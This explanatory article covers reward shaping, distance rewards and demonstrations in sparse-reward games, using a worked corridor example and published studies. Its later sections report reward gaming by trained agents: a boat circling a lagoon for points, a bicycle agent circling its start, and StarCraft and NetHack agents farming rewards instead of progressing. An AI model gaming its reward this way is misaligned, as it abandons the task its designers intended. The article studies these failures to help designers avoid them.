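# Reward shaping with distance rewards and a few human demonstrations in goal-directed games

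## Sparse rewards, shaping rewards and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the *reward* after each action. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward.

In many games, the agent gets a reward only when it completes the task. For example, it may have to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal square, and it scores nothing until it reaches that square. Such a reward is called *sparse* because it is zero almost everywhere. A new agent acts more or less at random, and if it never happens to complete the task, it has nothing to learn from.

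Designers have two common remedies. They can add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that guides the agent during training. The original reward, which defines success, is called the *task reward*. In games where the agent has to get somewhere, the shaping reward is often a *distance reward*, which depends on how far the agent is from its current target. Designers can also record a few *demonstrations*, which are human playthroughs, each stored as a sequence of states and usually actions.

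### The corridor example

A very small game is enough to show the difficulty.

A corridor has eleven cells in a row, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 4. There is a key in cell 0, which the agent picks up by stepping there. The goal is cell 10, behind a door that opens only if the agent has the key. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. Moving into an end wall or the locked door leaves it in the same cell. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the game, and 0 at every other step.

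Researchers test their methods on larger games of the same kind. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes a grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green square. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for succeeding, which shrinks the longer it takes, and 0 for failing. In the KeyRoom task from MiniHack, another collection of test games, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in a locked room.

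A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the corridor, it consists of which cell the agent is in and whether the agent has the key. The state must include the key because the best move from cell 4 is left without it and right with it. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent in a state. An *episode* is one play of the game from start to end. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can be random, such as "left, right or stay with equal probability".

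The *return*, G, is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, at most 1, is the number by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In the corridor γ = 0.99. The shortest solution takes 4 steps left to the key and then 10 steps right to the goal, 14 in all. The formula does not discount the first reward, so a reward on the fourteenth step shrinks 13 times, and the return is 0.99¹³, or about 0.88. With γ = 1 every episode that ended at the goal would have a return of exactly 1, however long the agent dawdled, and nothing would favour the short route.

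The *value function* V is the average return that an agent can expect from a state s if it follows the policy π from there on:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π].

The *action value* Q is the same average for an agent that first takes some particular action a, and only then follows the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π].

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in any state, and V* and Q* are its value functions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, points out that an agent needs only Q* to play perfectly, because the best action in state s is the a that maximizes Q*(s, a).

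In the corridor, V* at the start is 0.88, as just calculated. A policy that picks among the three actions at random has a value of about 0.18 from the same position, because it always reaches the goal eventually but usually late. Under optimal play, the action values at the start are 0.878 for left, 0.869 for stay and 0.860 for right. They are close because each wasted step reduces the return by only one per cent.

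How does an agent come to know such numbers? One of the simpler methods, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects it after each step. Torrey (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, gives the correction as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. Suppose every estimate starts at 0. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every r is 0 and every estimate on the right-hand side is 0, so the correction changes nothing. The agent can walk up and down the corridor for a thousand steps and know no more than it did at the outset. The first success then alters a single estimate, the one for going right from cell 9 with the key, and it takes further visits to carry that value back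 towards the start. Torrey accordingly counts two costs of a sparse reward. The agent takes longer to find the reward at all, and it needs more repetition to work out which actions earned it.

### What random search costs

We can calculate how long the first success takes in the corridor. Set the stay action aside for the moment, so that each move goes left or right with probability ½. Let h(d) be the average number of moves the agent needs to reach a target d cells away. After one move it is either one cell nearer or one cell further off, and so

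h(d) = 1 + ½h(d − 1) + ½h(d + 1), with h(0) = 0.

There is also a limit to how far the agent can stray. Call it N cells from the target; at that distance, a move away from the target hits a wall and leaves the agent in place. The solution is then

h(d) = d(2N + 1 − d).

On the way to the key, the target is d = 4 cells away and the locked door stops the agent at cell 9, so N = 9 and the trip takes 4 × 15 = 60 moves on average. From the key to the goal, both d and N are 10, so the trip takes 10 × 11 = 110 moves on average, for a total of 170. One action in three is a stay, so each move takes 1.5 steps on average and the whole search takes 170 × 1.5 = 255 steps. This is about eighteen times the length of the shortest solution, but it still takes a computer very little time.

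Random exploration takes longer in two dimensions. In a room the agent can pass one cell to the side of the key and wander off, whereas any path to the far end of a corridor goes through every cell on the way. A random walk from one corner of an open 11-by-11 room to the opposite corner takes about 760 moves on average, against 110 from end to end of the corridor, although the shortest route only doubles, from 10 moves to 20. The average search time grows slightly faster than the number of cells, while the shortest route grows only with the side of the room. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) measures the difficulty of exploration by a related quantity, the average time a random walk takes to visit every state. Exploration tends to be easier when this time is shorter.

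*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) shows that in most ordinary grid worlds, where every move has a matching move back, the number of steps random search needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The common claim that it grows exponentially is therefore wrong for an open room. The growth becomes exponential when mistakes undo progress, as in the paper's example of a chain of states where one action leads a step forward and the other leads back to the beginning. A random agent takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the end of a chain of length n.

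The corridor becomes such a chain if any move in the wrong direction sends the agent back to cell 4 without the key. The agent then needs 14 correct moves in a row, each with probability ½. This takes 2¹⁵ − 2 = 32,766 moves on average, or about 49,000 steps including the stays. The shortest solution is still 14 steps long and worth 0.88.

Adding more subgoals makes the reward harder to reach in the same way. In the original corridor, the agent keeps the key once it has it, so the figures for the two legs, 60 and 110, add up. But if the agent can die on the way, or if the episode has a time limit, it must achieve every subgoal within one attempt, and the chances of achieving each one multiply. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) discusses a well-known example, an Atari game of keys, ladders and traps. To get the first key, a player must go down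 a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder. If each step had a one in ten chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be one in 100,000. In the real game, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

Key-and-door grids are somewhere in between. The agent keeps its key, but it has limited time, and it must face the right square and use separate actions to pick up the key and open the door. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two sizes of the Door Key game with only the sparse reward. They used PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, and gave every agent 3,000 episodes. The agents ended with a success rate of 99.8% on the 5-by-5 grid, but only 2.3% on the 8-by-8 grid, which has about two and a half times the area. Longer training might well have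 improved the result on the larger grid, but these results give a fair idea of how suddenly a method can fail as the grid grows.

### What each aid supplies, and what it assumes

A shaping reward, written F, is a number that the designer adds to the task reward at each step. In the corridor, it might be a small bonus for every step nearer to the key and, once the agent has the key, for every step nearer to the goal. The agent then gets feedback on its direction at every step. It no longer has to wait about 255 steps for its estimates to change, because the first step left already gives a higher reward than the first step right.

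Shaping can raise success rates greatly, but not reliably. On the 8-by-8 grid, agents without shaping succeeded 2.3% of the time, while Wang and colleagues reached 100% in the same number of episodes with a hand-written shaping reward. In FourRooms, a game in which the agent crosses several rooms to a goal, their hand-written reward lowered success from 27.2% to 17.7%.

To design a distance reward, the designer must already know which objects matter, in what order, and that being nearer to them means being nearer to success. The order is essential in the corridor, where an agent rewarded only for its distance to the goal would walk to the locked door, away from the key. Even with the right target, a distance reward can be misleading. Torrey gives the example of a taxi on a grid. Rewarding the taxi for reducing its distance from its destination, counted in rows plus columns, would help on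 open ground, but it is counter-productive in the standard version of the game, which has walls.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* objects to shaping in principle, because it holds that a reward should express what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and still lose the game. The chapter suggests putting such advice into the agent's initial policy or value estimates instead. A defender of shaping can reply that the shaping reward F exists only during training and that the task reward still defines success. We think this partly answers the objection, but the agent learns from the sum of the task reward and F, so the danger in the chess example remains. A shaping reward of the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state, removes that danger under certain conditions.

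A demonstration instead shows that a complete solution exists and what it looks like from beginning to end. The player fetches the key before opening the door, so nobody has to write that order down. Torrey asked a colleague who had never played games to watch a video of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and describe it. The colleague reported that "the cowboy had to go get something and bring it up there." He had understood the plan, though he probably remembered none of the individual moves.

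Most methods use demonstrations more literally, as behaviour for the agent to imitate. Salimans and Chen instead started the agent's episodes from states in the recording, at first just before the end, and moved the starting point back as the agent learned to finish from there. In the corridor, the first episodes would start at cell 9 with the key in hand, from where even a random agent needs only 30 steps on average to finish. On a test problem where each wrong action meant starting again, this reduced the training needed to learn a sequence of N actions from exponential in N to roughly N². With a single recording of about 15 minutes of play, their agent outscored the demonstration in Montezuma's Revenge, though training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

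This approach assumes that the game can restart from any recorded state, which is easy in an emulator and often impossible elsewhere. Other uses of demonstrations don't need restarts, but all of them assume that someone can play the game well enough to make a useful recording. A few playthroughs also cover only part of the game. The shortest solution of the corridor passes through 15 of its 20 possible states. It misses cells 5 to 9 without the key, which is where an agent ends up if it sets off in the wrong direction. In a larger game, the fraction covered is tiny. A successful recording also tends to reveal little about dangers. As Torrey notes, a player who avoids the skull never shows what happens to one who touches it, so the agent has to find that out for itself.

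### Three ways of being misled

An agent that trains with these aids can go wrong in three ways, which call for different remedies.

- The shaping reward can change which policy is best, as seems to have happened when a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step taught one of Wang and colleagues' agents to walk in circles.
- Learning can stall at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that small changes make worse although a much better one exists, even though the best policy is the same as before; an agent stuck behind a wall, as near to the key as it can get without first walking away, is the typical case.
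- The trained agent can succeed in every level it has practised and still pursue a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal such as closeness to the key, so that it goes after the wrong thing in new levels where the two come apart.

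## How a distance reward is built and why it speeds learning

To build a distance reward, a designer chooses the agent's current target, divides the distance to it, d, by a reference distance, D, and multiplies by a weight, c. The designer then adds the result, F, to the task reward, r. In the corridor, the target is the key until the agent has it, and then the goal. Distance is measured in cells. D is 10, the longest distance in the corridor, and c is 0.1 in all the examples below.

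Distance is easy to measure on a grid but can be hard to measure elsewhere. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the simplest distance reward as −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where φ and ψ convert the state s and the goal g into a common form so that d can measure the distance between them. On a grid, both functions return coordinates. If the agent sees only a picture of the screen, someone has to write or train these functions.

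The agent must also know which target is current, as it does in the corridor, where the state includes the key. In *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Lee (2022) included the current sub-goal in the agent's input and deducted a point for every step beyond the shortest route to it. Lee also trained a separate network for the sub-goals, because an agent with a single network hovered around the middle of the grid, where it had learned routes in both directions.

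### Four forms

Let d be the distance to the target before a move and d′ the distance after it. Designers can turn these into a reward in at least four ways:

- a closeness bonus at every step, F = c(1 − d′/D);
- a signed progress bonus, F = c(d − d′)/D, which is negative when the agent retreats;
- a progress bonus that ignores retreats, F = c · max(0, d − d′)/D;
- a terminal bonus, F = c(1 − d′/D) on the last step of the episode and 0 before that.

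For the agent's first move from cell 4, they come to:

| Form | Left (towards the key) | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Signed progress | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Progress, retreats ignored | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three forms all favour left from the first step, but the agent doesn't learn to go left equally fast with each. Suppose a Q-learning agent, with every estimate at 0, happens to try right first. With the closeness bonus it receives 0.05, so its estimate for right rises above the estimates for the two actions it has not tried, and an agent that mostly picks the action with the highest estimate will go right again the next time it is in cell 4. With the signed bonus the estimate for right falls below 0, and the agent tries something else. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*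 (2025) similarly reports that the speed-up from shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates, and that adding the same constant to Φ(s) for every state changes how well the shaping works, although in theory it should make no difference.

With the signed bonus, a retreat cancels an advance, so the total depends only on where the agent started and ended, as long as the target stays the same. If the bonus ignored retreats to avoid punishing necessary detours, an agent could collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth. The terminal bonus gives no guidance during the episode, but it ranks failed episodes. An episode that runs out of time without the key earns 0.09 if the agent is at cell 1 and 0.03 if it is at cell 7, whereas the task reward alone would give 0 in both cases.

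### What normalising changes

Dividing by D keeps the reward on the same scale from one level to the next. Without the division, and with the same weight of 0.1, the signed bonus for walking to a key would total 0.4 if the key were 4 cells away and 10 if it were 100 cells away, which is ten times the reward for winning. With the division, the bonus for approaching any one target never exceeds c, so the designer can compare c directly with the task reward. Dividing by D also weakens the signal in larger levels. One step forward earns 0.01 in the corridor but only 0.001 in a level where D is 100.

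The reward also depends on the choice of D. If the designer uses the starting distance of each leg, D is 4 on the way to the key and 10 on the way to the goal. Both legs then earn the same total, but a step towards the key earns two and a half times as much as a step towards the goal. The normalised distance can also exceed 1. For example, if the agent reaches cell 9 without the key, its normalised distance is 9/4 = 2.25 and its closeness bonus is negative. Capping the distance at 1 would prevent this, but the agent would then get the same reward in every cell from 4 to 9, so the reward would not indicate which way to go.

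Normalising does not make the reward safe. Within a single level, dividing by D has the same effect as choosing a smaller c, so if being near the target is a poor guide to success, it remains one after the division. Normalising also does not limit how much the agent can collect over time. The closeness bonus never exceeds 0.1 per step, but an agent that waits at cell 1, beside the key, earns 0.09 per step and in about ten steps collects as much as the whole game is worth.

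### The jump at the pick-up

When the agent steps into cell 0, it picks up the key and the goal becomes the target. Its distance to the target then jumps to 10, the maximum, instead of reaching 0.

This can give the most useful step of the game the lowest reward. If the program compares the distance before the step (1, to the key) with the distance after it (10, to the goal), the signed bonus is 0.1 × (1 − 10)/10 = −0.09. The three steps before it added 0.03, so the agent gets 0.06 less reward for fetching the key than for staying where it was. In games where picking up is a separate action, the distance jumps from 0 to D on that action, which reduces the agent's reward by the full weight c. The closeness bonus also drops, from 0.09 beside the key to 0 at the pick-up. If the reward has no penalty for retreats, the agent only misses out on 0.01.

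The designer can fix the two progress bonuses by measuring both distances to the target that was current before the move. The pick-up then earns 0.01, like any other step forward. The closeness and terminal bonuses need a different distance, because an agent that ends at cell 1 without the key still earns more (0.09) than one that ends at cell 3 with it (0.03). For these, the designer can use the length of the whole remaining route, which is the distance to the key plus 10 before the pick-up and the distance to the goal after it. This length falls by one with every correct step, from 14 at the start to 0 at the goal, and never jumps. Its maximum is 19, at cell 9 without the key. With D = 19, the agent without the key earns 0.042 and the agent with it earns 0.063, so the one further along the route now earns more.

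### Feedback within fewer steps

The best-known theorems about shaping identify shaping rewards that leave the solution of the task unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that these theorems do not establish that shaping helps. The theory of why it helps is more fragmentary.

One explanation of the benefit, from Adam Laud and his doctoral adviser Gerald DeJong, uses what they call the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions between an action and informative feedback about it. Laud (2004), *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it exactly, using the states that an agent can reach by following some near-optimal policy. The task has a reward horizon of H if, in each of these states, an action that is nearly the best judged by the next H rewards alone is also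 nearly the best for the whole task.

In the corridor with only the sparse reward, an agent at the start has to look 14 steps ahead before any plan earns more than another, so the reward horizon is 14. The signed progress bonus, with the pick-up repaired, reduces the horizon to 1, because the agent can find the best direction by looking one step each way. Without the repair, the horizon is 11, because an agent at cell 1 has to look past the penalty of 0.09. The discounted bonuses on the way don't quite make up for that penalty before the agent reaches the goal on the eleventh step.

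Laud linked the reward horizon to learning time by analysing a simple algorithm that tries every plan of H steps from a state, chooses the best first action and moves to the next state. The corridor has three actions and no chance events, so there are 3 plans for H = 1, 177,147 for H = 11 and 4,782,969 for H = 14. The time the algorithm needs can therefore grow exponentially with the reward horizon, but it does not depend on the size of the game, because the algorithm never explores states far from a good route. These are worst-case figures. Laud notes that only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells on a grid lie within H moves, so a method that shared information between plans could do far better. Even random search solves the sparse corridor in about 255 steps.

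Laud then tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a 100-by-100 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one and a fifth of its moves went in a random direction. He divided the grid into bands and shaped the reward so that the agent received useful feedback only when it crossed into the next band. The width of the bands set the reward horizon, which ranged from 1 to 198. Each increase in the horizon from 1 to 10 slowed learning, and at 198 the agent learned almost as slowly as it did without shaping. But agents with horizons of 125 and 150 learned faster than those with 100, which Laud attributes to the walls of the grid and the larger rewards for crossing wider bands.

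The experiment is good evidence that the spacing of feedback matters. It is weaker evidence about hand-written distance rewards, because Laud computed his shaping from the true values of the states, which a designer does not have. He argues that the ideal shaping reward is the *opportunity value* of a move, which is how much better the new state is than the old one. A distance reward works to the extent that it approximates this value. In the corridor the approximation happens to be very good. Ignoring discounting of the next state, V* rises by 0.009 to 0.010 with each step along the shortest route, and the signed bonus is 0.01.

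### States the agent can ignore

Guidance can also reduce the area that the agent has to search. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analysed this for an agent that explores systematically. Their starting point was an existing algorithm, UCBVI, which adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried and so drives it to visit everything. They gave it a designer's estimate Ṽ(s) of the value of each state, together with a factor β, at least 1, that says how far the estimate may be too low:

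V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s.

The algorithm uses the estimate Ṽ to shrink the exploration bonus where Ṽ is small and to cap the agent's own estimate of a state's value at βṼ(s). It never adds Ṽ to the reward. The result is therefore about how much the information in a shaping reward can help, and it doesn't directly apply to an agent that learns from r + F.

The agent can rule out an action a in state s when even the most hopeful view of it falls short of the best available, by some margin Δ:

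r(s, a) + E[βṼ(s′)] ≤ V*(s) − Δ.

The agent needs to try such an action only on the order of (β × the largest Ṽ / Δ)² times before it stops trying it permanently. It can then ignore every state that it could reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side, so a good estimate lets the agent ignore the other half. In their bound, the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode below a given level is roughly proportional to the number of states that remain.

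The estimate has to be very accurate to rule out the states worth ruling out in the corridor, which are cells 5 to 9 without the key, a quarter of the total. Even if Ṽ equals V* exactly, a step right from cell 4 fails the same test with discounting only when β is below 1/0.99², or about 1.02. With more than 2% slack, the wrong direction still looks as if it might be better. Gupta and colleagues measured gains in their own mazes with β at 1.5 and 1.9, and they point out that smaller exploration bonuses save effort even where the agent cannot rule out any states. The gains were large in a double corridor, where half the states were irrelevant, and small in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. A poor estimate slowed learning considerably in both, because there were few routes to the goal and an error on one of them did a lot of harm.

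All this assumes that someone supplies a good estimate before training begins. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) studies how to learn such bounds instead. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes an agent that has to learn its shaping reward from its own attempts. In a small task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂, an agent with no aid needs at least 2^n₁ − 1 samples on average. An exploration bonus reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and adding the learned shaping reward reduces it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. When both numbers are 10, these come to 1,023, 220 and 22 samples. The learned reward reveals the solution only after the first success, so the agent needs the exploration bonus to reach that success. A distance reward instead contains information that the designer supplied before training.

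### When random play is already informative

The reward horizon doesn't always predict how hard a game is to learn. If a game keeps a running score but gives it all as reward at the end, the reward horizon is the length of the game, yet such games are often easy to learn. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure that handles this case.

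They imagine an agent that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each one with random play to the end of the game m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. In a game of T steps with A actions, this takes T²Aᵏm steps, which equals T²A^H if H = k + log_A m. They call the smallest possible H the *effective horizon*. When a single sequence of actions earns the only reward, H is about T. When every correct action earns a reward, H hardly depends on T, and it is just as low if the game gives all those rewards at the end. This favours the terminal bonus. Its reward horizon is as long as the episode, but random play from a better position tends to end nearer the target, which raises the average return.

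Even in the sparse-reward corridor, random play from the start ranks the actions correctly, with average returns of 0.199 for left, 0.174 for staying and 0.154 for right. The hardest choice comes just after the pick-up, where right averages 0.325 and staying averages 0.315. An agent would need several thousand random playouts of each action to tell these apart reliably, but only one step of each with the signed bonus.

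To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 game environments, including Atari games and key-and-door grids. In about two thirds of them, it was optimal to always choose the action with the highest average return when followed by random play. The effective horizon also predicted how long PPO would take to learn, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the standard worst-case bound. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same rule when the games repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The rule still came within 5% of the best return in more than half of the games.

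The 2023 study of deterministic games also included 77 shaped versions of 33 grid games. The correlation between the change in training time predicted by the effective horizon and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. This is weaker evidence than the authors suggest when they write that the effective horizon accurately captures the change. An older measure had a correlation of 0.70 for DQN but only 0.20 for PPO.

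### When the agent needs no help

The same experiment also indicates how much shaping helps. Three of the older measures don't depend on rewards, so they predict that shaping changes nothing. Their typical error was a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so in half the cases shaping changed the training time by no more than that. These figures presumably leave out the games where shaping matters most, those that an agent could solve only with shaping, because they have no unshaped training time to compare with.

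A distance reward adds little if the unaided agent already finds the goal often, as on the 5-by-5 Door Key grid. It may even leave the agent with a worse policy. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared rewards on a simulated robot arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. One group of agents received minus the distance to the target at every step, and 1 while the fingertip was inside it. Another received −1 at every step until the fingertip came to rest in the target, which ended the episode. The agents with the distance reward learned faster, but after training, the agents with the −1 reward reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one.

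How the episode ends seems to have mattered too, so the distance term is probably not the whole explanation. The first group trained in episodes of a fixed 1,000 steps. A third group trained the same way but received only the reward of 1 for being inside the target, and it also did worse than the agents that received −1 per step.

Vasan and colleagues also offer a practical test, which is to run the untrained agent for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. In their experiments, an average of ten hits was enough for learning to succeed without a distance reward. This threshold comes from robot tasks and one learning method, so it is only a rough guide elsewhere. By this standard, the corridor needs no distance reward, since a random agent reaches the goal about 78 times in 20,000 steps. In the version where any wrong move sends the agent back to the start, it would reach the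 goal about 0.4 times. When the count is low, a designer may be able to change the time limit after which an episode restarts instead of adding a distance reward, since Vasan and colleagues found that the count depends heavily on that limit.

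## How a distance reward changes the best policy

An agent that trains with a shaping reward maximises the sum of the task reward and F, and the best policy for that sum can be a poor way to play the game. In the corridor, the closeness bonus is enough to cause this. It pays 0.1(1 − d/10) at each step, where d is the distance to the current target after the step. To keep the sums simple, let the winning step pay only the task reward of 1. An agent in cell 1, beside the key, then has three main options:

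| Behaviour from cell 1 | From the task reward | From the bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait beside the key forever | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fetch the key, then wait beside the goal forever | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Fetch the key and finish | 0.90 | 0.42 | 1.3 |

Waiting beside the key gives a bonus of 0.09 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.99) = 9.0. If the agent picks up the key, the bonus falls to 0 and then rises by 0.01 per step until the agent reaches cell 9. Waiting there is also worth 9.0, but it starts nine steps later than waiting beside the key would, so its discounted value is 9.0 × 0.99⁹ = 8.2. The bonuses on the way add 0.34. Finishing gives a reward of 1 but ends the game, so the agent receives no further bonuses.

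No policy can collect more than 9.0 from cell 1, because no step except the winning one gives a reward above 0.09. The best policy therefore never picks up the key. The three totals rank in the same order from the starting cell, cell 4, where they are 9.0, 8.5 and 1.5. More training or a better algorithm would not help, because an agent that maximized this reward would walk three cells left and stand still.

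Measuring the length of the whole remaining route, with D = 19, fixes the drop at the pick-up described in the previous section, but the agent still does best by waiting, now beside the goal. The bonus is 0.042 per step beside the key and 0.095 beside the goal. From cell 1, waiting beside the key is worth 4.2, finishing is worth 1.6, and fetching the key and then waiting beside the goal is worth 9.2.

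### How small the bonus has to be

A small enough closeness bonus leaves finishing as the best policy. Return to the original bonus, with a weight of c instead of 0.1, and suppose the agent is in cell 9 with the key. It earns 0.9c for each step it waits, so waiting forever is worth 0.9c/0.01 = 90c. Finishing at once is worth 1. Finishing is better if

90c < 1, or c < 0.011.

We can get the same limit by looking at a single step. Waiting one more step reduces the discounted value of the final reward from 1 to 0.99, so the bonus for that step must be less than 0.01.

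An agent beside the key will finish only if the weight c is slightly smaller, because the goal is farther away. Finishing from cell 1 is worth 0.904 + 4.2c, which exceeds 90c only if c is below about 0.0105. With c = 0.011, the agent would finish if it were given the key, but it would never fetch the key itself.

In general, the limit on the distance reward's weight when the agent is beside the goal is (1 − γ)/(1 − 1/D), which depends mainly on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.999, the limit falls to 0.0011. With γ = 1 and no time limit, every positive weight is too large. A time limit caps the total reward an agent can earn by waiting, but an agent that can see the clock may still do best by waiting beside the goal and stepping in at the last moment.

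Another option is to turn the bonus into a penalty, F = −0.1d/10, which is the bonus minus a constant 0.1 per step. Subtracting this constant would make no difference if every episode had the same length, but it matters here because the agent can end the episode by winning. Every step short of the goal now incurs a penalty. From cell 1, waiting beside the key forever is worth −1.0 and finishing is worth 0.37, so the agent finishes.

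The penalty doesn't work in every corridor, though. Suppose the goal is 100 cells from the key and D is 100. Picking up the key then moves the target from 1 cell away to 100 cells away, and the agent is penalized throughout the walk. Finishing is worth −3.4 and waiting beside the key is worth −0.1, so the best policy is again to leave the key where it is.

### Stepping back and forth

A progress bonus that ignores retreats pays nothing for standing still, but the agent can collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

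Let the bonus be 0.1 for each step forward, which corresponds to a weight of 1 after dividing by D = 10. An agent that steps left and right around the start earns 0.1 at every second step, for a total of

0.1(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) = 5.0.

Finishing by the shortest route earns 2.1, counting the pick-up as a step forward. The best policy earns 5.6. It looks correct until the last step, fetching the key and walking to cell 9, but then it steps back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever.

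With the usual weight of 0.1, each step forward earns only 0.01. Stepping back and forth around the start earns 0.5 in total and finishing earns 1.0, so finishing remains best. Finishing stops being best at a weight of about 0.2. An agent in cell 9 that steps back and then forward again delays the final reward by two steps and so loses about 0.02, which at this weight equals the bonus for the step forward. This limit is almost twenty times as high as the one for the closeness bonus.

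A penalty for each retreat removes nearly all the net reward from such loops, and the potential-based form in the next section removes all of it. A fixed penalty per step is less reliable. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a line of four states leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Each step has a penalty of 1, and the designer adds a reward of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1. The example has no discounting, so an agent that repeats these two steps often enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

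### The bicycle, the ball and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

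Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of shaping come from rewards that are not potential-based. They describe a soccer-playing agent that was rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. This reward didn't depend on distance, but it had the same flaw as the one in the corridor, because the agent could repeatedly collect a reward meant for progress without making any.

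OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case, in which an agent was trained on a game's own score with no shaping reward added. The game, CoastRunners, is a boat race that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for finishing it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

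DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI reports that the agent scored more by circling than any boat could by completing the course normally, which supports this reading. At the least, finishing normally was no longer the best policy. The bicycle is a less certain example, because an agent that settles into circling may be stuck at a local optimum rather than following the best policy for its reward.

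Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that the layout of the game was partly responsible for the boat's circling. Rewarding an agent for items along a path is a reasonable way to make it follow the path, unless the items reappear. If the targets had been elsewhere, or there had been no lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle. A designer therefore can't judge a distance reward from its formula alone. For example, the progress bonus that ignores retreats would do no harm in a corridor with one-way doors between the cells, because the agent couldn't move back and earn the bonus again.

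### The same loops in other games

*AI Finds A Way* collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Most of its cases from games are several years old, but some closely match the corridor.

In a set of battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. When an enemy could regenerate its shields, the agents learned to leave it alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. Like the progress bonus that ignores retreats, this reward increased when the shields went down but didn't decrease when they recovered.

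The score in the dungeon game NetHack is more like the closeness bonus, because an agent can keep gaining points on the early levels. Researchers usually train agents on this score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended, because winning is so rare. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of making progress towards winning.

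An agent playing Pokémon Red got stuck in a similar way. Its designer, Whidden, rewarded it for seeing screens unlike any it had seen before, to encourage exploration. It left the first room quickly and then stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, where the picture kept changing. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

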